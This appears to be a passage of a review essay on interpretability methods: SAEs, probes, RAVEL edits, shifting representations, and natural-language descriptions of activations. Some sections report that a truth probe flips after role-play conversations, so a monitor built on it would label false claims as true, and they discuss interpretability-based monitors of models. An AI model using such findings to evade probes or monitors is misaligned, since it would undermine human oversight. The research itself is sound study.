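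A unit can still have several meanings. Eight objects have 256 subsets, and if each subset counted as a category, no unit could be polysemantic. A category therefore needs some use beyond describing the unit. Its members don't have to resemble one another, because people also form categories for a goal, such as things to save from a fire. But one neuron that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and it is hard to think of a use for a category that contains all four.

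Automatic scores of polysemanticity also depend on a choice of taxonomy. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) takes the examples that best illustrate a neuron, represents each as a vector, splits the vectors into two clusters and measures how far the clusters point in different directions. The similarity measure of the model that produces the vectors takes the place of a list of concepts. If that model groups pictures mainly by setting, a neuron for wood that responds to wooden spoons in kitchens and pencils in offices will look polysemantic.

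### One neuron, three descriptions

Even a unit that seems to have one meaning may seem that way only because of the texts a researcher used. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied several neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and listed the ten sentences that most activated each neuron in each of four collections of text. Neuron 221's top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels were about characters taking something out of a bag or a pocket.

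Annotators found a shared pattern in the top sentences for 80% of the neurons and 82% of randomly chosen directions, but in only 14% of sets of sentences picked at random. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

This happens mostly because each collection occupies its own region of activation space, and sentences that lie close together tend to be about similar things. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore often come from one neighbourhood and share a topic, but the neighbourhood differs between collections. Some of the patterns may also be imaginary, since annotators differed a lot in how readily they found them.

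BERT computed neuron 221 in the same way on Quora and Wikipedia, so its meaning stayed the same, but people inferred that meaning from different samples. Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for directions that keep their meaning, by checking whether a given word becomes steadily more or less common as a neuron's activity rises. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but of only 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce almost no pairs of the latter kind, so some directions do keep their meaning across collections, but most of the trends were specific to particular collections.

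### Words with several senses

Ambiguous words allow a more controlled test, because dictionaries list their senses in advance. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half. For example, "space" means outer space in one sentence and a gap between someone's teeth in the other. For each sentence, they found the SAE latent that was most active on the word. An SAE passes if this latent is the same for both sentences when the meanings match and different when they don't.

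With SAEs for GPT-2 small, accuracy rose with dictionary size and levelled off at about 49,000 latents. SAEs began to separate word senses better at around the sixth of the model's twelve layers, which suggests that the model determines a word's sense gradually from context. SAEs with an ordinary ReLU did better overall than JumpReLU or TopK SAEs. However, the TopK SAEs had between 96 and 384 active latents, far more than the 32 to 80 in those that Gerasimov and colleagues compared, so this ranking may not apply to sparser SAEs.

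The test scores SAEs against a single taxonomy of senses, in which an open space in the jungle and the space between someone's teeth have the same meaning. An SAE with separate latents for wide areas and narrow gaps would therefore lose points. An SAE can also pass by making the wrong distinction. Minegishi and colleagues checked which tokens each top latent made more likely. For outer space, these included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For "ball" in the sense of a dance, they included "oons" and "istics", which complete "balloons" and "ballistics", so that latent seems to track the letters of the word. The SAE still passes on this pair because a different latent was most active for the ball used in sport. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active latent may reflect something other than the word's meaning.

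*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines the difference between sorting by sense and sorting by form. A unit that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and texts about money is mixed by sense but uniform by form. The paper reports that 18% to 36% of the latents active on ambiguous words follow the form. It also found that neurons that ignore sense identified the word with 85% accuracy but its sense with only 42%, and that switching them off had little effect on how the model processed senses. The paper's main example of a latent is less convincing. A public database labels it "intensifying adjectives", but it fires on 232 unrelated words, whatever their sense. These words don't share a form either, so the latent isn't uniform by sense or by form.

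Retraining can separate some of these senses. Levinson used the training method that penalises blended latents and obtained separate latents for edible cookies and website cookies, and for a sudden flash and Adobe Flash. Whether this is an improvement depends on the research question, since someone studying how the model spells would have had more use for the original latents.

Grammar raises the same difficulty. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) found groups of latents that reliably accompany nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, but these groups also fire on words of other classes. "After" and "since", for example, can be prepositions or conjunctions. If a class has only a few fixed words, such as "the" and "a", latents for individual words can cover the whole class. The group then matches a grammatical category even if no latent represents it.

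### Factuality over a conversation

In these tests, the context affects which latents are active. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked whether context can also reverse a direction that seems to have a clear meaning. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a Google chat model. They prepared yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and ran the model on each one with the answer "Yes" and with the answer "No". They then trained a probe on the activations at the answer word to distinguish true answers from false ones. They summarized the results with a margin, which is the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one, summed over all questions. A positive margin means the probe tends to score true answers higher.

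In the first test, the researchers told the model that it was opposite day and gave it two examples of inverted answers. The margin for new science questions turned negative, and a direction for ethical answers also reversed. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to find a direction that worked for both.

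This sturdier direction reversed too. The researchers replayed two conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, which came from earlier research, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. After each conversation, the margin was negative for questions on its topic but roughly unchanged for general questions. The model's own answers shifted in a similar way:

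| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% correct | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

Whether a model has conscious experiences is debatable, so the chakra questions are the clearer case.

Lampinen and colleagues think that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped depending on which side was speaking. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had hardly any effect, so false claims in the prompt are not enough to cause the change. A conversation in which Gemma wrote its own replies had much the same effect as a replayed one. The change was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4B version.

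The evidence comes from a few conversations, and mostly from one family of models. Qwen3 14B, a model from another company, showed the same reversal on opposite day, but it answered the harder questions too unreliably for the other tests.

### Can a prompt rearrange concepts?

A prompt can also change which concepts lie close together in a model's activations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, assigned unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" to points on a grid or a ring. The prompt was a random walk through this layout, a long list in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. As the list grew, the model's activations for the words came to reflect the layout. But Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found that models often have trouble applying such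 a layout when a later part of the prompt requires it.

The words in the random walks had no strong arrangement beforehand. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) tested whether a prompt could override an arrangement that the model already had. They gave the model a scrambled order for the days of the week and told it that the normal order no longer applied. They then correlated the distances between the days' activations with distances around the scrambled circle and around the usual one. In a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average correlations over ten scrambled orders were 0.87 for the scrambled circle and −0.03 for the usual one. When the prompt arranged the same days in a tree, the distances followed depth in the tree instead (0.67), and the circle disappeared.

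The model also used the new order. When the researchers replaced the activation for the day in a question with that of another day, the model always named the day after the replacement in the order given by the prompt, whether scrambled or usual. Smaller models were less consistent. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters kept the usual ring, and Llama 3.1 8B formed no clear ring for the new order.

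The correlations come from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. At the token for the day itself, the activations still followed the usual order, and the new order replaced it only later in the sentence. The usual ring might stay unchanged while later computation applies the new rule to it. David and Fomin leave open whether the model builds a new arrangement or reconfigures the stored one. When Park and colleagues used random walks to teach a new order for the days, the usual order remained dominant, perhaps because examples have a weaker effect than an explicit rule or because their study measured something different.

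A scrambled week is an arbitrary order, not a taxonomy that people use. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) came closer to comparing taxonomies. They put each of about 1,000 words into short prompts about its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. They then measured how far and in what direction each word's activation moved from its position in a neutral prompt.

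They emphasise that each word moved differently, and no single axis explained more than 15% of the variation. But the movements also had much in common. Their reported spread implies that directions typically differed from the average by about 38 to 50 degrees, compared with 90 for random directions. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves the distances between them unchanged, so only the part of the movement that varies from word to word can regroup the words. This part is not random, since words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, and the movements in one model helped to predict those of other words in another model.

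Hu and colleagues conclude that concepts are stable because the relations among them stay consistent, and flexible because context moves each concept differently. But their evidence for consistency compares different models in the same contexts, so it does not show that the relations within one model stay the same when the context changes.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, compared contexts within one model. They showed Llama 3 70B between one and 120 examples of naming an object from its description, then had it name other objects the same way. The similarities among concepts after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with those after 120 examples, and the correlation rose to 0.97 after 24 examples. The similarities therefore depended little on which examples the prompt contained. However, every prompt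 set the same naming task, so no prompt called for one taxonomy over another.

None of these experiments uses the prompt to select between established taxonomies of the same objects. A researcher could test this directly with the household objects by asking about function in one prompt and origin in another, then checking whether the spoon moves closer to the whisk in the first and to the pencil in the second. The prompts about categories and sensory properties would suit such a test, but Hu and colleagues measured how words moved and how well models agreed, not which words ended up together.

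### Removing one latent in many contexts

If meaning lies in use, as Smith argues, a latent with one meaning should have the same kind of effect wherever it fires. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), using three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. They removed a latent from the reconstruction in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed. Each removal gives one direction of change, and these directions are similar if the latent affects the output consistently.

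They expected that whether a latent keeps one meaning would depend on what it does. A value-like latent carries the same information, such as facts about Paris, wherever it fires. A pointer-like latent supports the same operation, such as copying the word that came after an earlier phrase, on whatever the prompt supplies.

To find pointer-like latents, they used three tasks that the model can solve only from the prompt:

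- continuing a repeated sequence of random words
- giving the label that the prompt has attached to certain trigger words
- applying rules about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin"

A fourth task, translating single words, also draws on vocabulary the model learned in training. The researchers kept latents that were active in at least 90% of a task's examples. For value-like latents, they used a task from the RAVEL benchmark about which country a city is in.

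These results combine all three SAEs and exclude latents with too few usable contexts. A pointer-like latent counts once for each task in which it was selected.

| Effect on the output | Value-like | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| Some other simple structure | 2,058 | 3 |
| Diffuse | 2,589 | 74 |
| No pattern that the method could classify | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

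Consistent directions were rare in both groups. About a fifth of the value-like latents had effects with some simpler structure, usually because the changes stayed within a few dimensions. Hardly any pointer-like latents had such structure, yet they clearly affect the model's performance. In the TopK SAE, removing the nine latents for the trigger-word task reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 94% on average.

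A latent's effects can vary between contexts even if its meaning doesn't. A latent that helps copy a word should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another because its function is the same in both. The effects of value-like latents can vary for a different reason. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a latent for France might favour other countries in one sentence and words connected with other languages in another. A single label may fit such a latent, but researchers can't predict from the label what strengthening or removing the latent will do in a particular sentence.

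The figures for value-like latents may also be too low. In the ReLU SAE, the selection procedure picked 12,900 latents for the city–country task, a fifth of the dictionary, and many of them presumably have little to do with countries. The procedure picked 2,828 latents in the TopK SAE, where 36% had effects with a low-dimensional structure, compared with 14% in the ReLU SAE.

### Do the features change, or do the probes fail?

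The reversal of the factuality direction has two possible explanations. The direction may come to represent something else during the conversation. Or the model's features may stay fixed, and the probe may have found a direction that merely correlates with truth in the probe's training contexts.

A small example shows that fixed features could be enough. Suppose u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. A true answer adds +u to the activation, and a false one adds −u. An answer that fits the model's current role also adds +2v, and one that doesn't adds −2v. In an ordinary conversation, true answers fit the role, so they give u + 2v, while false answers give −u − 2v. A probe based on the difference between the two groups points along u + 2v, and a true answer scores 1 + 4 = 5.

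When the model plays a believer in chakras, a true answer about chakras no longer fits the role, so its activation is u − 2v and its score is 1 − 4 = −3. The false answer scores 3. The probe's classification of the two answers has reversed, although both features mean what they did before. General questions are unaffected, because a believer in chakras can still say that sound does not travel through a vacuum.

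"True" and "fits the role" are cross-cutting ways to sort answers, but the ordinary training examples contained only answers with both properties or neither. Opposite-day prompts add examples in which the expected answer is not the true one. These examples help only if following an opposite-day instruction and playing a role involve the same feature. If they involve different features, the probe can learn to ignore the opposite-day feature and still rely on the role-playing one.

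*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for fixed features. The researchers instructed Llama 3.1 8B either to be honest or to lie about simple statements, then compared the direction from false to true statements in the two conditions at each layer. The two directions were roughly parallel once the model had separated true statements from false ones, but they began to diverge in the middle layers and were almost opposite by the later ones. The direction for left and right behaved similarly when the model had to describe a scene from someone else's viewpoint.

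One explanation is that the earlier directions reflect whether the statement is true, while the later ones reflect the answer the model is about to give. A lying model answers "false" to a true statement, so a fixed direction for the coming answer would look like a reversed direction for truth. Yang and colleagues also copied the activity of a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, from lying runs into honest ones. This shifted the model towards lying and rotated the direction, but they caution that the two effects may share a cause.

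The role-playing results fit this account less well. Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal in the first layers where their probe worked, about a third of the way through the model, so they saw no earlier stage at which the probe scored true answers about chakras higher than false ones. But they trained their main probe only on general questions, so another direction might still have separated true from false claims about chakras.

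Lampinen and colleagues ran an intervention whose results are harder to explain as probe error. They found a direction in the model's activations, just before the answer, that predicts whether "yes" is correct. With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made the model answer "yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, adding it made the model answer "yes" less often to questions about chakras. The added vector was the same, so the rest of the model must have processed it differently. For questions about consciousness, the effect was similar before and after the conversation.

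Even so, the model could have a fixed feature for truth that later layers turn into "yes" in one role and "no" in another. The feature's meaning then stays the same if we define it by what activates it, but changes if we define it by how later layers use it.

Fixed features are the simpler explanation of the factuality results, because they also account for the stability of the general questions. But a defender can make this explanation impossible to refute by responding to every failed probe with another feature, such as "true according to this character". Proposing such a feature is informative only if a direction found in a few roles also works in roles that were not used to find it. If every role needs its own feature, the list of features grows with the number of contexts. Under either explanation, a monitor built from the original probe would have classified the false claims about chakras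 as true.

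## Can probes and interventions show which categories a model uses?

A probe is trained to predict whatever labels the researcher chooses, so a researcher can train one probe on function and another on origin without assuming that either sorting is the correct one, or that a single list of features contains both. But a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the categories the model uses. And because the true answer in ordinary conversations is usually also the one that fits the model's role, a probe trained on such answers could have learned either category.

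### How easily a probe can succeed

A linear probe on a layer with d dimensions has d + 1 parameters, one weight per dimension plus an offset. Requiring a particular score for one object gives one linear equation in those parameters, so d + 1 objects give as many equations as unknowns. If the objects' activations are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the equations have a solution for any choice of scores. Some probe will therefore score any chosen group of these objects +1 and the rest −1, separating them perfectly.

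The eight household objects need only seven dimensions for this. If their activations are in general position, a probe can fit all 127 ways of splitting them into two groups, including the split that separates the spoon, the pan lid and the coin from the rest. If they lie at the corners of a cube, with one edge direction each for function, origin and appearance, a probe can fit only 51 of the 127. It can pick out the kitchen objects or any single object, but it can't group the wooden kitchen objects with the metal objects from elsewhere.

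GPT-2 small's layers have 768 dimensions, so a probe can fit any two-way labelling of 769 objects in general position. Thomas Cover's 1965 formula gives the share of labellings it can fit for larger sets: almost all for 1,000 objects, exactly half for 1,538, and about 6% for 1,600. Perfect accuracy on 1,000 training objects is therefore almost worthless as evidence. Researchers test probes on objects not used in training, where a probe trained on random labels should do no better than guessing.

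This safeguard can fail if the same words occur in both sets. Barez and colleagues describe 2016 to 2019 as the years when probing flourished and found many kinds of information in model activations. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check how much of probes' success came from memorisation. They gave every word a fixed random label and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, probes with a hidden layer did nearly as well on random labels as on real ones. Linear probes were about as accurate on the real labels but much worse on the random ones, so they were more selective.

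A selective probe can still have learned the wrong taxonomy. In the earlier example of mostly steel kitchenware, a probe for "kitchen" could learn "steel" and still pass its control task, because steel is a real category. A better test would use objects that belong to only one of the two categories, such as wooden spoons and steel nails.

Researchers can also check a method by applying it to a network that has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the analyses did not correct for the number of comparisons. Researchers have also obtained plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks from probes, SAEs and even causal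 analyses. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. For a probe, one of those alternatives should be a different taxonomy that fits most of the same labels.

### Different orderings along different lines

In 2022, Gabriel Grand and others described semantic projection, which recovers several orderings from one set of word vectors. They gave the example of dolphins and alligators, which are similar in size, although alligators are much more dangerous. To order animals by size, they drew a line from "small" to "big" and projected each animal's vector onto it. A line from "safe" to "dangerous" gave a different ordering. The results agreed with human judgements for a range of objects and properties.

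In a space of several hundred dimensions, for almost any ordering of a few dozen animals, some line will produce it, by the same argument as for probes. The result is informative because Grand and others fixed each line using words for its two ends, rather than searching for a line that matched the human judgements. However, their vectors came from older models that give each word a single vector, so the study doesn't show that a language model uses these orderings to produce its answers.

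Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested whether directions for categories affect a model's output. They used hierarchies such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. For each level, they fitted a linear map from the activation for an item, such as "Tokyo", to a later activation for the name of its parent, "Japan". Inverting the map gave each parent a direction in the space of the items' activations. They classified each item by the parent direction that had the largest dot product with its activation. They then subtracted the direction for the item's actual parent, added the direction for another, and checked whether the new parent became more likely than the old one in the model's output.

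On Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent 75% of the time, and the swaps succeeded 56% of the time. Random directions of the same length succeeded only 0.14% of the time. The researchers also tested the maps on branches they had not used for fitting, such as Asia and Africa after fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, so memorising particular places would not have helped. When they shuffled the parent labels at test time, accuracy fell below 2% in all four models. This is a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's, because the maps had already been fitted to the correct labels. It confirms that the maps match items to their own parents, but it doesn't show that the method would fail on an invented hierarchy.

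The test for a successful swap was also lenient, since the new parent only had to rank above the old one. It became the top choice among all the answer options in 31% of cases. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the parents of organisms with 80% accuracy, but swaps succeeded only 12% of the time. The categories were easy to read from the activations, but these directions had little effect on the answers. The model may use other directions for the same categories, or not use the categories at all in this task.

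The levels of the hierarchy did not always agree. The maps put Leping, a city in China, in India but also in Eastern Asia, and classed the dolphin as both a cetacean and a fish. Each level has its own map, so the method doesn't force the answers to form a tree. The labels in the datasets do form a tree, however, because every item has exactly one parent. For instance, Shohei Ohtani is listed as a baseball player but not as Japanese. The study therefore provides evidence for several levels of one taxonomy, but leaves open whether changing someone's profession in the model would also change their nationality.

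### Moving Paris to Japan

RAVEL, a benchmark that Jing Huang and others introduced in 2024, tests whether a method can change one attribute of a thing without changing the others. To change the country Paris is in, for example, a researcher copies part of a model's activation for "Tokyo" into its activation for "Paris". If the edit works, the model says that Paris is in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and the isolation score measures how often the others stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

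With an SAE, the researcher copies the strengths of some latents from Tokyo and keeps the rest from Paris. A mask trained on labelled examples determines which latents to copy, so the SAE's RAVEL score depends on labels even though the SAE was trained without them. The mask can also pick thousands of latents, as it did for Hoang and colleagues, so an SAE can score well even if no single latent represents "country".

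A score of 0.5 is easy to achieve. An edit that changes nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, and one that replaces Paris with Tokyo entirely has roughly the opposite scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the best trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B scored about 0.72 to 0.74, a little less than halfway from 0.5 to a perfect score of 1. When Huang and others introduced RAVEL, a supervised method that searches for subspaces controlling each attribute separately had the best results. They used Llama 2 7B, so their scores are not directly comparable with the SAE scores.

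This kind of edit can distinguish dictionaries that reconstruct activations equally well. Suppose a researcher wants to give a blue square the colour of a red circle. If the dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and each shape, copying the colour latents turns "blue" off and "red" on, which gives a red square. If it has nine latents, one for each colour-shape pair, only "blue square" is active for the first object and only "red circle" for the second. Copying latents can't produce a red square, because the "red square" latent is off for both objects. The nine-latent dictionary therefore fails this test, even though it has a lower loss than the six-latent one.

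The test can't distinguish the plain colours and shapes from the tilted version, which adds a vector v to every colour direction and subtracts it from every shape direction. Copying the colour latents in the tilted version gives (red + v) + (square − v), which is again a red square. The edit can therefore confirm that colour and shape are separable, but it doesn't determine a unique direction for either.

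Whether leakage counts against a method depends on how the attributes are related. Country and language cross-cut, since Paris and Geneva share a language but not a country, while Geneva and Zurich share a country but not a language. It is therefore reasonable to test whether a method can change one without the other. But a city's country almost always determines its continent. If a model infers the continent from the country, then changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia, yet RAVEL would count this as leakage. Sakata and colleagues changed only an item's direct parent and found that the model's answers about higher levels sometimes changed to match, which they treat as a success.

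Leakage between cross-cutting attributes also has several possible explanations. The layer may store both attributes in overlapping directions, or the method may have found poor directions. Later layers may also derive the language from the country, just as a person told that Paris was in Japan might expect its residents to speak Japanese. A successful edit is easier to interpret, because it shows that part of the layer's activity can control the country without affecting the language. But the edited activation may be unlike any that ordinary text produces, so success doesn't show that the model normally handles the two separately.

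### Dictionaries built from known attributes

If researchers know which attributes matter for a task, they can build a dictionary from them and use it as a standard for judging SAEs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for sentences in which, for example, John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, and GPT-2 small has to complete the sentence with "Mary". They described each sentence by the recipient's name, the giver's name and which of the two comes first. These ways of sorting the sentences cross-cut, because any name can play either role and appear in either position.

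The dictionary approximates each activation as a sum:

activation ≈ average + u(recipient) + u(giver) + u(order)

To find the vector for "the recipient is Mary", the researchers average the activations of all sentences in which Mary is the recipient and subtract the average over all sentences. With the coloured shapes, this method gives "blue" minus the average of the three colours. Shifting the colour and shape directions by v does not change the result, because the activations stay the same. The method therefore resolves the ambiguity that sparsity did not, but only because the researcher supplied the taxonomies and the formula requires the vectors for each attribute to average to zero.

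The averages fully separate two attributes only if the attributes vary independently. In the example where 90% of kitchen objects are steel and 90% of the others are wooden, the vector for "kitchen" would also contain 0.4 × (steel − wood). Researchers who write artificial sentences can avoid this by combining names freely, but they can rarely do this with real objects and texts.

The supervised dictionary captured the information that GPT-2 needed for the task and allowed precise changes to each attribute. Some SAEs trained without labels on sentences from the task edited the attributes about as well. SAEs trained on general text also contained interpretable latents for the task. But SAEs tended to split what looked like one concept into many latents, so their latents did not necessarily match the attributes one to one, even when editing succeeded.

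Makelov and colleagues call the choice of attributes "a crucial modeling decision". They chose these three because earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 small uses them to solve the task. Other sets did no better in their tests, and one that could in principle express more ended up approximating the same features with different variables. This is useful evidence that some sets of categories fit a model's computation better than others, since a different set could have done better in the tests. But it comes from one narrow task that researchers already understood well. For most of what a language model does, nobody knows which attributes to put in the dictionary.

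### What partly random dictionaries can do

Good scores on these tests would be more convincing if dictionaries that had learned little scored badly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that were limited in what they could learn. The first learned its encoder but kept its decoder directions random, and the second learned its decoder but kept its encoder rows random. The third learned both, but every decoder direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

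The first row of results comes from JumpReLU SAEs and the second from BatchTopK SAEs, all trained on Gemma 2 2B:

| Test | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing on RAVEL | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Differences were smaller when the researchers used single latents to classify texts by properties such as language or sentiment. At one sparsity setting, accuracy was 70% for both the trained SAE and the version with a random decoder, and 65% with a random encoder. Some of an SAE's 73,728 latents will match a given category by chance. Written descriptions of latents also predicted where the latents fired almost as well when the decoder stayed near its random start (88%) as when it was fully trained (90%).

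However, the dictionaries that came closest to the trained ones were not very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 is easily large enough to represent a learned feature. The SAEs with fully random parts did clearly worse on reconstruction and on RAVEL, where a trivial edit already scores 0.5. The results are strong evidence that the tests can't validate a dictionary, but they don't show that training adds nothing.

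An experiment with artificial data shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance in activations while recovering few of the features that produced them. The researchers generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features, while a TopK SAE recovered almost all of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the TopK SAE recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

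### Do different standards favour the same dictionary?

Researchers can prefer one decomposition to another because it gives better control over the model, provides a shorter description, is more useful for a task or agrees better with human labels. The coloured shapes with fixed strengths are simple enough to compare these standards directly:

| Standard | Best dictionary |
|---|---|
| Lowest L1 | Colour-shape pairs |
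| Changing colour without changing shape | Colours and shapes (plain, tilted or with a default shape) |
| Shortest description | Colours and shapes with square as the default |
| Agreement with labels for colours and shapes | Colours and shapes (plain or tilted) |
| Agreement with labels for exact combinations | Colour-shape pairs |

Description length is the number of bits needed to send both the dictionary and the information for reconstructing each activation. There are nine equally common activations, so specifying one takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The total is the same whether a code specifies the pair at once or the colour and shape separately, at about 1.58 bits each. But the dictionaries differ in size, with nine directions for the pairs, six for colours and shapes, and five if square is the default. The five-direction dictionary therefore gives the shortest description, but it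 has no latent for "square", and few people would choose it as the most natural way to describe the shapes.

Correlations can change the result. In the example with steel and wooden objects, coding material and function separately takes two bits per object. Coding their combination takes only 1.47 bits, because steel kitchen objects and wooden objects from elsewhere are so common. Both dictionaries have four directions, so the one for combinations gives the shorter description. Someone who wants to change an object's material without changing its function still needs the separate categories.

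How useful a set of latents is depends on the task. A filter for blue squares could use a single pair latent, while a filter for anything blue would need all three pair latents that involve blue. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted usefulness as its main standard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress empirically. This approach doesn't need one decomposition that is best for every problem.

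Agreement with human labels is easy to measure, but as a test it partly assumes that the model uses the labelled categories. A dictionary that follows those categories will score well even if the model uses different ones. Makelov and colleagues raise this concern about benchmarks built from concepts that are meaningful to people but may not match the model's computation.

The standards also give conflicting results on real models. In the random-baseline tests, SAEs with decoders near their random initial values had the best RAVEL scores but explained less variance than trained ones. In Qwen3 14B, directions that accurately identified organisms' categories gave little control over the model's answers. Causal effects are the most relevant evidence about which categories a model uses, because they depend on how later layers process the activation. But they also depend on which edits and outputs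 the researcher tests, and several dictionaries can support the same successful edits.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes using a network's own neurons instead of learned dictionaries. He argues that the later layers of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, looked incoherent mainly because of architectural problems and weak interpretability tools, not superposition. With ordinary architectural improvements and no change to model size or training data, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the broader claim as a working hypothesis.

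Neurons have an advantage over SAE latents because the network computes with them, so they weren't selected by a second training objective. But deciding that a neuron is easy to interpret still requires human categories. This argument for neurons also doesn't apply to the residual stream of a language model, which has no privileged basis.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to break a whole model into components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary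 line of defence. Lindsey says the work is urgent because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

Some of these tools still use a fixed vocabulary. The Jacobian lens uses a linear map to turn an activation into a list of tokens that indicate the concepts the activation represents. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers improved it by fitting separate maps to clusters of activations and combining the maps, mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor results. Tokens are easier to read than unlabelled latents, but the lens can show a category with no token of its own, such as "comes from a tree", only through related words.

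An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its input combines one or more activations with a question in ordinary language (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). A researcher could give it the activation for the spoon and ask whether the object is used in the kitchen, then ask whether it comes from a tree. The oracle doesn't need separate labels for each question, but the question still determines which taxonomy it applies. A negative answer is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept, because *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

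A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations without needing a question about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two modified copies of the model under study. The first describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the first copy when the second reconstructs the activation accurately. After training, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, so even an accurate description could leave out a category that accounts for little of the variance.

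Accurate reconstruction doesn't require readable text, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the describing model for moving too far from what it had learned. The descriptions kept the summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings, and may also have kept some of their categories. If the summaries usually sorted texts by topic and format, the descriptions would probably do so too, even if the model used other distinctions.

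*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not that it describes what the activation does. For instance, "wooden spoon" might be enough for the second copy to reconstruct an activation that represents kitchen use, wood and a long shape, because the copy has already learned what spoons are like. "Long brown kitchen tool" might work equally well. The reconstruction score would not show which of these properties the original model represented separately.

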